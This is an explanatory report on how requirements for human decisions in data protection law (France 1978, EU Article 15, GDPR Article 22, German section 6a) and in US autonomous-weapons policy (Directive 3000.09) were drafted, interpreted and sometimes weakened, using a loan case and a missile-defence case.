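# How legal and military requirements for human decisions have been weakened, 1978 to 2026

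## What a human-decision requirement is and how it can be weakened

A human-decision requirement is a rule in a law, treaty or official policy that a person must make, approve, supervise or be able to review a decision. France put such a rule in its data protection law in 1978. Others are now in European data protection law, American weapons policy, road traffic treaties and the statutes that govern public offices. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight of, or involvement in, decisions made with algorithms.

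Lawmakers have required human decisions for different reasons. Crootof and colleagues list several roles for the human, including correcting the machine's errors, justifying the outcome, taking responsibility for it, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and slowing the process down. A rule can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

A human-decision requirement is weakened when its text, or the way authorities interpret it, changes so that the same case requires less human involvement than before. A weaker requirement is not necessarily a worse one. Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators often add a person carelessly, in ways that set up both the person and the larger human-machine system to fail.

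### The loan case and the missile-defence case

In the loan case, someone applies to a bank for credit. A credit agency computes a low score from data about the applicant, the bank's procedure suggests a refusal, and a clerk confirms it. A human takes the last step, but the score may have determined the outcome before the clerk saw the file.

In the missile-defence case, a battery guards a base with soldiers on it. The battery can fire at incoming objects faster than its crew can assess them, and a crew that insisted on judging each object might lose the base. Over thirty states had air, rocket and missile defences with human-supervised autonomous modes, according to a 2016 report by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that Crootof and colleagues cite.

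### What the person has to do

The most demanding rules require a person to make the decision. A clerk, for example, must read the application and reach a view, treating the software's score as one piece of information among several. Other rules let a machine propose a decision but require a person to approve it before it takes effect. Under a duty of supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Finally, a rule can provide for after-the-fact review, which is a right to have a person look at a decision a machine has already made. EU law on online platforms works this way for content moderation. A contribution to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German blog on constitutional law, explains that software may take a post down and that "appropriately qualified staff" become involved only at the complaint stage.

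Engineers and soldiers say a human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop more loosely, as an individual involved in a single algorithmic decision. The same hardware can fit either description, because orders and settings determine the human role as much as engineering does. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

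The strength of a human-decision requirement depends on the quality of the person's involvement as well as its place in the sequence. Formally, approval is a stronger requirement than supervision. In practice, a clerk who approves refusals all day with no time to open the files exercises less judgment than an officer who supervises an air-defence battery, having studied the airspace and decided when to switch the battery on, and who stays ready to switch it off.

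Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence says it is wrong. For example, a clerk might confirm a refusal even though the payslips in the file contradict the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, addressed the problem in a September 2025 paper on human oversight. *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, includes among the myths the beliefs that automation has no influence on human judgment and that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on how human oversight breaks down, attributes many failures to factors outside the supervising person's control and warns against making that person a scapegoat.

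In data protection law, human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence and information to change the result, and does more than formally sign it off. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the central European rule, covers only decisions about a person "based solely on automated processing", so whether it applies depends on what human involvement counts legally. The EU's data protection regulators, then grouped in the Article 29 Working Party, wanted more than a "token gesture", according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary. They wanted the reviewer to be able to change the decision and to assess all the relevant data. A Dutch regulator's consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention (2025)*, likewise takes "solely" to mean without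 meaningful human intervention. On that view, a loan decision that a clerk merely confirms still falls under Article 22.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Operator-supervised systems, which a person can override, also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, operator-supervised ones a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones a human out of the loop. These terms fit the directive's categories only roughly, because semi-autonomous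 systems include "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch without further approval.

Under the directive, the design of all these weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators when they use force. The department does not define the phrase. The Congressional Research Service interprets it as requiring humans to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate autonomously without a human in the loop. Campaigners and many states have proposed a rival standard, meaningful human control, which Just Security considers equally ambiguous.

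### How firmly the different texts bind

A treaty binds the states that join it, but in many countries it applies to companies and citizens only through national law. Within the EU, a regulation such as the GDPR applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to write its own law to achieve a set result. The EU legislature can amend both, and the Court of Justice makes the final ruling on what they mean. A statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court with the power to strike it down does so.

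Regulators' guidance carries less weight. The cover of the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) describes the group as an "independent European advisory body". Banks follow such guidance because the regulators who issue it also investigate them, but a court can read the law differently. Some official papers don't interpret the law at all; the EDPS (2025) expressly declined to do so in its paper on oversight.

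A US Defense Department directive, unlike an EU directive, is an internal order. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad. The department can also rewrite the directive. Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, and its current rules for such documents, *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), describe them as "living documents" and require a yearly check that they agree with the current administration's policies. The secretary or deputy secretary signs directives, and either can also set policy by memorandum, outside the normal process. The public sees these memoranda only if the department clears them for release.

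Congress has set one condition on changes to Directive 3000.09. The secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the committees have no veto. The directive can also be changed quickly. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The department's ordinary timetable for reissuing a directive is 160 working days.

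A statute would be harder to undo. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the phrase would be just as open to interpretation in a statute, and any precision in the draft comes from the more specific duties the committee placed around it.

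### Six ways a rule weakens

The examples in the table are invented, and all of them use the loan case or the missile-defence case.

| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities read a trigger word narrowly | A refusal counts as "solely" automated if the clerk merely confirms it | Any human step, even a signature, takes the refusal outside "solely" |
| The required act shrinks | The crew must approve each launch | The crew must be able to halt the firing |
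| Lawmakers add an exception | A clerk must decide every loan application | A clerk must decide every application above a set sum |
| Lawmakers add a deeming provision | A bank officer must take the decision | The law treats the software's output as the officer's decision |
| A ban becomes a right to complain | The bank may not refuse a loan by machine alone | The bank may do so, and the applicant may ask for a person to look again |
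| A precise duty becomes a flexible standard | An officer must identify each target before firing | Commanders must exercise "appropriate" judgment |

A narrow reading is the hardest of these to notice because the text of the law stays the same, even though it may now cover far fewer cases.

A deeming provision is a legal clause that treats a condition as met, or a machine's output as an official's decision, whatever the facts. It lets lawmakers keep the old requirement in law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic still requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since 2022 it has deemed that requirement satisfied while a qualifying automated system is driving.

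Replacing a ban with a right to complain shifts the burden from the institution to the individual. The rejected applicant has to learn that a machine made the decision, know about the right and use it, and has no loan in the meantime. A right to complain hardly works for the missile battery, since no review can bring back an aircraft shot down by mistake. This may partly explain why weapons policy relies on flexible standards and on duties that apply before anyone fires, such as testing, training and design approval.

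There is a reasonable case for flexible standards. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations argued in 2016 that the right level of human judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. A fixed rule that suits a slow ground vehicle could make a missile defence unusable. But a flexible standard also makes it hard for anyone outside the department to tell when the department has broken it.

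### The fixed-case test

A rule has been weakened for a given case if it requires less of a person after a change than it did before, and it has become stricter if it requires more, whatever its drafters called the change. The comparison must use the same facts, including the same score, the same clerk and the same amount of time.

Suppose regulators have required that the clerk in the loan case examine the file and have the power to overturn the suggested refusal, and the highest court then rules that a signature is enough. This is a softening, because the law now requires only a signature from the clerk instead of an assessment, even though its wording is the same.

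The missile-defence case is more complicated because several duties apply at once. The 2023 directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend places or vessels with people on board against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they engage equipment and not people. The battery therefore doesn't need senior review, but it must still meet the standard of appropriate human judgment, and to stay exempt it must let an operator step in and terminate an engagement. If the department dropped the words "operator-supervised" from the exemption, a battery that no one could interrupt would also qualify. That would weaken the rule for this case without changing the language about human judgment.

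The test compares only duties, so it does not measure the effects of new technology. If a new radar halves the time available to the crew while the directive stays the same, the human role has shrunk but the rule has not been weakened. The result also applies only to the case tested, because one amendment can relax the rules for loans and tighten them for medical records. If a standard is vague both before and after a change, the test may give no clear answer. In that case, a report can state only which specific duties the new text has dropped or added.

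Three other things resemble softening. One is clarification, which settles a doubt about a text without lowering what it already required. When the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in 2023, Breaking Defense reported that a Department of Defense official called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Another official, Michael Horowitz, told reporters that the timing was due to a rule on renewing directives every ten years. Officials have an interest in describing the update this way, so their description needs checking against the two texts. Clarification is hardest to distinguish from softening when an authority rules on a word for the first time. If the word's meaning was unsettled, the ruling may disappoint one side without lowering any earlier requirement.

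The department's original directive of November 2012 established policy on autonomous weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and did not revise an earlier directive on the subject. Critics can fairly call a first rule like this permissive, but to call it a weakening they would have to show that an older, more general rule, for instance in the law of war, had required more.

Breaking a rule does not by itself weaken it. The law firm DLA Piper describes governance documents that keep a person "in the loop" while the actual workflow gives that person little time or information. A bank that runs its loan desk this way may be breaking the law. But if the regulator reviews the loan desk and accepts it as compliant, the regulator weakens the rule by adopting a new reading that other banks can rely on.

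## The first legal limits on decisions made by computer, 1978 to 2016

### The French law of 1978

In *Minding the machine* (2000), the legal scholar Lee Bygrave traced data protection law's limits on automated decisions to the French act of 6 January 1978. The act's final text, in the French Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen. Article 2 contains two bans that differ by one word.

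The first rule barred courts from basing any decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing of information that defined the person's profile or personality. The second used the same wording for administrative and private decisions, except that it barred such processing only as the "seul fondement", the sole basis.

A French judge deciding whether to release a prisoner therefore could not rely on a computed personality profile, even as one factor among several. A civil servant or a bank could rely on one heavily, provided that the decision also had some other basis. By using the word "sole", parliament accepted that computers would help judge people in government offices and companies. It set no minimum weight for the other basis and did not mention the person taking the decision. The requirement for a human decision was only implied, because somebody presumably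 had to supply the other basis and weigh it against the profile.

In the loan case, the refusal is a private decision, and a score built from someone's record of paying bills plausibly assesses behaviour. But Article 2 does not specify whether a clerk who confirms the suggested refusal adds a second basis for it. Article 3 gave the applicant a separate right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Both articles predate most of the systems they later governed, and in 2018 France loosened the rule for administrative decisions.

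### How the rule entered European law

Few countries copied France at first. Bygrave found similar provisions only in Portugal's law of 1991 and Spain's law of 1992. The rule spread through the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive (95/46). *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017) treats Article 15 of the directive as the predecessor of GDPR Article 22.

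The first draft appeared in the European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990). It followed the French rule for administrative and private decisions almost word for word but left out the stricter rule for courts. Bygrave quotes the Commission as saying that it aimed to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. If an institution based a decision on someone's "data shadow" alone, that person had no chance to influence the outcome.

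In 1992 the Commission added the worry that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to the output of increasingly sophisticated software, which it said had "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias, but it fits awkwardly with the ban on solely automated decisions that it was meant to justify, because an official who defers to the machine still signs the decision. The ban helps against deference only if "solely" covers decisions that an official signs without thinking.

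The Commission seems to have intended that. Its 1992 commentary allowed data processing as an aid but insisted that "human judgement must have its place", giving the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely on a computerised psychological test. The European Parliament had proposed allowing such decisions if the person consented. The Commission refused because it considered consent a poor safeguard when the two sides are not on equal terms, as with a job-seeker and an employer.

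The wording changed with each version:

| Text | Decisions covered | What the processing had to do |
|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 (rule for offices and companies) | Administrative or private decisions assessing human behaviour | Define the person's profile or personality |
| Commission draft, 1990 | Administrative or private decisions assessing a person's conduct | Define the person's profile or personality |
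| Commission draft, 1992 | Administrative or private decisions adversely affecting the person | Define a personality profile |
| Directive, 1995 | Decisions with legal effects or a significant effect on the person | Evaluate certain personal aspects, such as creditworthiness |

The directive widened the rule by no longer requiring a full personality profile, but narrowed it by requiring a legal or significant effect, which the French law had not required. Every version kept the word "sole" or "solely".

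National governments and interest groups had plenty of time to comment. CIPIL, a law research centre at Cambridge, lists dozens of drafting documents from 1990 onwards, including comments from the Banking Federation in February 1993. But Bygrave found that the drafting papers did little to clarify Article 15.

### The four conditions of Article 15

Article 15 required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions. Bygrave identified four conditions that all had to be met for the right to apply: there had to be a decision, it had to have legal effects or significantly affect the person, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and that processing had to evaluate personal aspects of the person.

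Bygrave read the term "decision" broadly, as taking a stance towards a person that the decision-maker is likely to act on. On this reading, an organisation cannot escape the rule by calling the result a plan or advice. Software can also make decisions, either because its logical steps are close enough to human reasoning or because a human programmed it. In the loan case, the bank's refusal is clearly a decision. The credit agency's score is harder to classify, because the agency forms a view of the applicant but the bank acts on it.

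**Legal or significant effects.** A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties, but "significantly" is vaguer. Bygrave thought that a significant effect need not be financial, and that the indignity of being judged by a machine might be enough in some circumstances, though the person's own reaction could not decide the question. The Commission had considered sending a brochure to a computer-selected mailing list too trivial to count. A decision can be significant even if it leaves everything as it was, as when a lender refuses a loan or an employer tests a group of applicants and hires none of them.

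The article applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Read literally, this condition would have excluded every decision, because people write the programs. Bygrave proposed asking whether any person had exercised real influence on the outcome. Under this test, a decision formally made by a clerk is still solely automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before it became final.

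On that reading, Article 15 applies when a clerk merely confirms the refusal, but not when the clerk studies the payslips, thinks about the score and then follows it, even if the clerk follows it every time. The files in the two cases may look identical to an outsider, and the bank holds the evidence of what the clerk did.

The directive's examples of personal aspects were performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. Bygrave concluded that these aspects had to be somewhat complex and concern a person's character. A bank that refuses credit after an automated analysis of payment history is evaluating such an aspect, since the article names creditworthiness, but a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty is not. Bygrave was less certain about a pension claim that a computer decides from income and assets, but thought there were solid grounds for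 including it.

So the applicant whose file nobody examined meets every condition, at least on Bygrave's reading. But member states also had to allow exceptions. An organisation could leave a decision entirely to a computer when entering into or performing a contract, if it granted the person's request or took "suitable measures" to protect their legitimate interests. The directive gave one example of such measures, arrangements that let the person put their point of view. A law could also authorise automated decisions if it laid down safeguards.

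Under the directive, an applicant had no right to a human decision if the bank's software approved the loan. Bygrave objected that approval could still harm applicants, because the software might overlook facts that would have earned them a larger loan on better terms, and they might never notice. If the software refused the loan, the bank had to offer a safeguard. In 1992 the Commission had suggested that the bank defer its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The directive mentioned only letting applicants give their point of view, though Bygrave presumed that the bank had to hear it and take it into account before making a final decision.

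As Bygrave understood the right, even a successful objection only required the bank to critically review the criteria behind the automated decision, not to change them or add new ones. Bygrave compared Article 15 to a "house of cards" because the right didn't apply if any one of its conditions was missing.

### British notices and a German ban

Article 15 required member states to grant people a right, but it did not require them to ban decisions made by machine. A state could allow such decisions until somebody objected, or it could forbid them, subject to the exceptions. Bygrave noted that Norway had chosen the right to object and Belgium the ban.

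Britain made the right depend on written notices. Under section 12 of the *Data Protection Act 1998*, a person could write to an organisation in advance and require it not to make any significant decision about them solely by automatic means. Without such a notice, the organisation could go ahead, but it had to tell the person as soon as reasonably practicable that it had done so. The person then had 21 days to demand a reconsideration or a new decision, and the organisation had another 21 days to reply with what it intended to do. If the organisation failed to comply, a court could order it to reconsider.

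Section 12 would have helped few loan applicants. It exempted decisions about whether to enter into a contract if the organisation either granted the request or took steps to safeguard the person's interests, "for example, by allowing him to make representations". Neither the advance notice nor the duty to inform applied to an exempt decision. A bank that let rejected applicants make their case in writing therefore did not have to provide a human decision or, under section 12, tell them that a computer had rejected them.

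Germany chose a ban, in section 6a of its federal data protection act. The ban had exceptions like those in the directive, but it applied even if the applicant hadn't sent a notice. ULD (2005), a study of credit scoring by the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, called section 6a a "Verbot" (ban).

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*, a bill that became law in 2009, added a sentence to section 6a under which a decision is solely automated if no person has assessed its substance. This put something close to Bygrave's reading into statute. It made clearer that a refusal is still solely automated when a clerk merely confirms it, and it made the law stricter if a court might otherwise have accepted the clerk's signature as a human decision.

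### The SCHUFA judgment of 2014

It was still unclear how the German ban applied to credit agencies. SCHUFA, the best-known German agency, sells scores to banks, mail-order firms and mobile phone companies, which make their own decisions about customers. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a woman whose car finance had at first failed because SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information. SCHUFA had sent her a credit report and an overview of the data behind her score, but she wanted to know how it had calculated the score from that data.

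The court rejected her claim. According to *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014), a press release from Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, the court held that an agency must disclose the personal data used in the calculation. The agency did not have to disclose how it weighted the data or which comparison groups it used, because the legislature had wanted to protect the score formula as a business secret.

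The court also took the view that scoring led to an automated individual decision only if the body responsible for the decision acted on the score alone, without any further examination of substance. Section 6a did not apply if the score merely prepared a final decision by a human. The court therefore looked at what the bank did with the score. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice looked instead at the earlier step of calculating it. According to cep's *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, the Court ruled that, under certain conditions, this calculation is itself a decision that the law in principle forbids.

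The agency knew how it had produced a loan applicant's score, but under the German reading of the law, it had not made a decision about the loan. The bank had made the decision, but it could say that a clerk had made it, and it did not necessarily know the formula. The commissioner, Jörg Klingbeil, objected that people can exercise their data protection rights effectively only if they know which data others collect about them and how they evaluate that data.

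The ruling was still not a softening, because no earlier German rule had clearly required a person to take part in calculating a score.

### Why so few people used the right

FIDIS, an EU-funded research project on identity and profiling, looked for court cases on Article 15 and found none. The lack of cases is imperfect evidence that the rule failed, because a bank that complied by employing a human reviewer would not have appeared in a judgment. But several features of the rule made lawsuits unlikely whether or not banks complied.

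One reason was timing, since in 2000 Bygrave still considered fully automated decisions of the kind Article 15 described "far from widespread". Computers helped to set credit ratings, insurance premiums and welfare payments, but people were usually still involved, and an organisation could easily answer any complaint by pointing to them. Citizens in many countries also had less need of a new right against public authorities, because administrative law already gave them broad rights of appeal.

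Applicants also had to find out that a computer had made the decision. The directive gave them a right to learn the logic involved, but Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *No Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making*, concluded that this right "has not proven an effective transparency mechanism". Most member states had limited it to how a system worked in general, so applicants did not learn why the system had turned them down. Many people did not know of or use even simpler rights. In a German survey of about 2,000 people, reported in bank und markt's *Preisgestaltung im Retail* (2015), only 43.3 per cent knew that they could get a free disclosure from every credit agency once a year.

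An applicant who satisfied all these requirements could expect the lender to review the file again, but not necessarily to grant the loan. That was a small reward for a lawsuit over four ambiguous conditions, and Bygrave complained that there was little authoritative guidance on them.

European authorities did not treat the rule as essential either. When the Article 29 Working Party set out what counted as adequate data protection in countries outside the EU, it classed the rule as an additional principle for particular kinds of processing rather than a basic one. It still wanted the rule in the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, which governed transfers of personal data to the United States, but the agreement did not include it.

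### A narrow rule, and a softening in France

Most of Europe did not weaken its legal limits on automated decisions in these years. Countries that had no limit adopted one, and British loan applicants, whose right under section 12 was weak, were no worse off than before. The texts of 1978 and 1995 already contained the weaknesses that later disputes would expose. Most importantly, they did not define what made automated processing the "sole" basis for a decision, and the 1995 text added an exception for contracts.

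France, by contrast, weakened an older and stricter rule. Its 1978 article made no exception for contracts. In August 2004, when France revised its law to carry out the directive, parliament provided that certain decisions would not count as based solely on automated processing. These included decisions on concluding or performing a contract, if the person had been able to submit comments.

This was a deeming provision. If a French bank refused a loan on an automated profile alone, with no clerk involved, the refusal was unlawful under the 1978 wording but lawful after 2004 if the applicant had had a chance to comment. The directive's preamble had stated that harmonising national laws "must not result in any lessening of the protection they afford". The reform kept the ban on court decisions based on automated profiles.

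## US weapons policy up to the 2012 directive on autonomy

Before November 2012, the US Department of Defense had no public policy on autonomy in weapons. Its forces had to obey the law of war, and older directives covered the purchase and legal review of new weapons, but no published rule set out how much of the decision to fire had to be made by a person. Officials did discuss the question in the department's plans for unmanned systems, and their statements there are the closest thing to an earlier requirement for human decisions in the use of American weapons.

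### Defences that already fired automatically

Some American weapons had long been able to fire without a person approving each shot. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, detects incoming missiles and shoots at them automatically. Aegis, the Navy's shipborne radar and missile system, and Patriot, the Army's air-defence missile system, also have automatic modes. Crews make their main decisions early, when they judge the threat, choose the settings and switch on the automatic mode. They then watch the system and can stop the firing.

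The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, a technology plan, notes that the United States had operated human-supervised defences for manned ships and installations "for decades". The plan divides autonomy into four levels. At level 1 a human operator makes all the decisions, and at level 4 the system turns general goals into tasks by itself, although a person can still step in during an emergency. The department placed the supervised defences at level 3 and its armed drones at level 1. It had therefore accepted both drone operators who chose each target and missile-defence crews who might only watch.

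Supervision did not always prevent mistakes. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Department's outside advisers, links greater autonomy in platforms to new kinds of failure that had contributed to friendly-fire deaths. One of the studies it cites for this is about the Patriot missile system's performance in the second Gulf War.

### Plans and forecasts, 2009 to 2011

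On 23 June 2009, the secretary and chief of staff of the Air Force approved a plan for unmanned aircraft that ran to 2047, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). Its planners expected computers to cut the time needed for some combat decisions to millionths of a second or less, which would leave no time for a person to approve them. People would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", monitoring how aircraft carried out certain decisions, and one pilot might direct a swarm.

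The planners wrote that, before permitting this, political and military leaders would have to resolve the legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for a machine's mistakes. They wanted those discussions to happen soon so that the technology would not develop without guidance. If leaders agreed, commanders would set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops, and people would be able to override the aircraft. The plan shows what the Air Force hoped to do, but it gave no commander authority to let an aircraft choose its own targets. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced it less than five years later.

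Officials planning for the whole department in 2009 were more cautious about the timing. They expected a human operator to keep full control of the decision to launch a missile from an unmanned system "for a significant period into the future", and thought it was unlikely to be fully automated until the department had examined the legal and safety concerns.

The 2011 roadmap contains the firmest statement, which a reader could easily mistake for a rule. The Department of Defense wrote that, for the foreseeable future, decisions over the use of force and the choice of individual targets for lethal force "will be retained under human control in unmanned systems".

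But the sentence covered only unmanned systems, so it did not affect the automatic defences on crewed ships. It also had no end date, and it appeared in a technology development plan, which was not binding in the way a directive is. Just before it, the department wrote that policy guidelines "will especially be necessary for autonomous systems that involve the application of force", which suggests that adequate guidelines did not yet exist.

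According to the roadmap, the department wanted more autonomy because the Air Force needed 1,750 pilots to keep 65 drone patrols in the air around the clock, and budgets were tight. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had complained in 2010 that analysts stared at "Death TV" for hours to find a single target. Most of the savings would come from automating flight and the search through video, neither of which requires a machine to decide whether to fire. Still, the department warned that autonomy could cause "a loss of human attention to vital oversight" in potentially lethal matters.

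### The Defense Science Board's report

The Defense Science Board published its report in July 2012, four months before the directive. The department had asked the board to identify opportunities to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", a phrase that the Federation of American Scientists reported as the board's own recommendation. The board did find that the department was underusing autonomy, and it blamed poor design, weak coordination of research, hurried deployment and operators' lack of trust in the systems.

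Most of the board's examples of proven but underused technology were unrelated to killing, such as automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points, and returning to base after a loss of communications. Citing the report as a call for machines to select human targets is therefore an exaggeration. The report was also only advisory and, according to its opening pages, did not necessarily represent the department's position.

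The board's one recommendation relevant to human-decision requirements was that the department stop classifying systems by "levels of autonomy", as the 2011 roadmap had done, because a single system can be at several levels at once. A drone might fly itself while a person chooses its target. A rule about a particular function, such as selecting targets, therefore fits the drone better than a rule that assigns one level to the whole system.

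### What the directive required

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), a commentary on the directive's later version for the research institute CNAS.

The Department of Defense centered its 2012 directive on who selects the target. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system was nearly identical to the one in the 2023 reissue. A "human-supervised" autonomous weapon system had to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

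In a semi-autonomous system, a person had to select the individual targets or "specific target groups". Software could find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator had selected and time the shot. The category also included missiles that lock on to a target after launch. For these, the crew's tactics had to "maximize the probability" that the missile's seeker found only the selected targets, but did not have to guarantee it.

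The directive did not define "specific target groups". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) summarizes the directive with the looser phrase "types of targets". A missile ordered to find and destroy any tank in a valley is semi-autonomous if the operator only has to choose a type of target. If the operator must choose particular tanks, the missile is autonomous and a much stricter procedure applies.

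The 2012 text already required all these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording does not explicitly require a person to approve each attack, and because it mentions commanders as well as operators, the judgment might come well before the weapon fires. A separate paragraph required the people who authorised, directed or operated the weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

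Other requirements were more concrete. A weapon had to complete its engagements within the time its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to stop or request human input. Trained operators had to be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. The department also required realistic testing against adversaries who adapt.

The level of approval depended on the weapon's intended use:

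| Intended use | What a person had to do or be able to do | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, lethal or non-lethal | Select the target or specific target group | No |
| Human-supervised local defence of a manned base, ship or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, without selecting people as targets | Intervene and stop the firing | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic attacks | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | No |
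| Any other use | Exercise "appropriate" judgment, under a design that senior officials had approved | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

The exempt weapons still had to go through the department's ordinary approval process. The others needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before development, the three officials had to make sure that the design allowed appropriate human judgment and guarded against failures and loss of control, that the developers had a plan for testing, and that lawyers had completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they had to look at test results, training and controls, and lawyers had to complete a full review.

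The three officials could also ask the deputy secretary to waive these requirements, except the legal review, "in cases of urgent military operational need", a phrase the directive did not define. A waiver could remove the officials' duty to check that the design allowed appropriate human judgment, but the general rule requiring such a design would still apply.

### The missile-defence case

Suppose that in 2013 the Army wants a new battery to guard a base with soldiers on it. Once the crew switches on the automatic mode, the battery selects which incoming rockets to shoot at and fires without the crew's approval. That makes it an autonomous weapon system under the 2012 directive. If the crew can stop it in time to prevent unacceptable damage, it is also human-supervised.

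The 2012 directive, like the 2023 version, doesn't require senior review for such a battery, because it defends a manned base locally against sudden or massed attacks and does not select people as targets. Its developers must still test it and give it usable controls, and the Army must train its crew. During an attack, the crew doesn't have to approve any individual shot.

The three senior officials would have to approve the battery if nobody could interrupt its firing or if the base had no people on it. It is less clear whether they would have to approve a battery that fired at crewed aircraft. The directive excluded "selecting humans as targets" from the exemption, but it did not specify whether a system that fires at an aircraft is selecting the pilot.

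The directive required at least as much of crews as any earlier published rule. Crews had used automatic modes for decades, and the directive added duties on design, testing and training to the existing procedures. Human Rights Watch had few objections to this part of the policy. It did not want to ban systems like Phalanx, which it regarded as automatic rather than fully autonomous because they carry out programmed steps in a structured setting.

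### An attack on a person

Suppose the military wants a drone to kill an enemy commander. If an operator identifies him on a screen and selects him, and a missile then homes in on him, the weapon is semi-autonomous. It can be lethal, and it needs no senior review. The operator's role is substantial because it includes deciding who the target is.

The 2012 directive prohibited an unmanned platform with semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and engaging a new target by itself if it lost communications. It did not prohibit the platform from continuing an attack on a target the operator had already selected. Of the directive's requirements, the ban on selecting new targets is the closest to the promise in the 2011 roadmap.

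A different drone might search an area, decide by itself that someone matches a description of an enemy fighter, and fire. This drone is autonomous, and no exemption covers it, because it selects its target without an operator and uses lethal force against a person. Having someone watch the screen with a stop button would not make it exempt, because the exemption for supervised systems covers only local defence and excludes people as targets.

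All three officials must therefore approve the drone twice. They could refuse, but they could also approve it, because the directive does not ban autonomous weapons that kill people. The directive would not require an operator to confirm each person's identity before the drone fired. The officials would have to be satisfied that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate" judgment. They might decide that this required human confirmation, or they might accept a commander's decision to send the drone into a particular area for a limited time. The Congressional Research Service has since interpreted the same standard as allowing a weapon to operate without a human in the loop.

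### A moratorium, a licence or a first rule

Two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch (2012) announced *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The organisation called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them, arguing that they would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm they caused. A summary by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, also titled *Losing Humanity* (2012), mentions predictions that these weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years.

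Human Rights Watch cautiously welcomed the directive. Its 2013 review called the policy "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons", subject to waivers. It took the list of exempt uses to mean that autonomous weapons could use only non-lethal force unless senior officials made an exception. AFCEA, an association that publishes a defence trade magazine, likewise described the directive as a ten-year moratorium that high-level officials could override.

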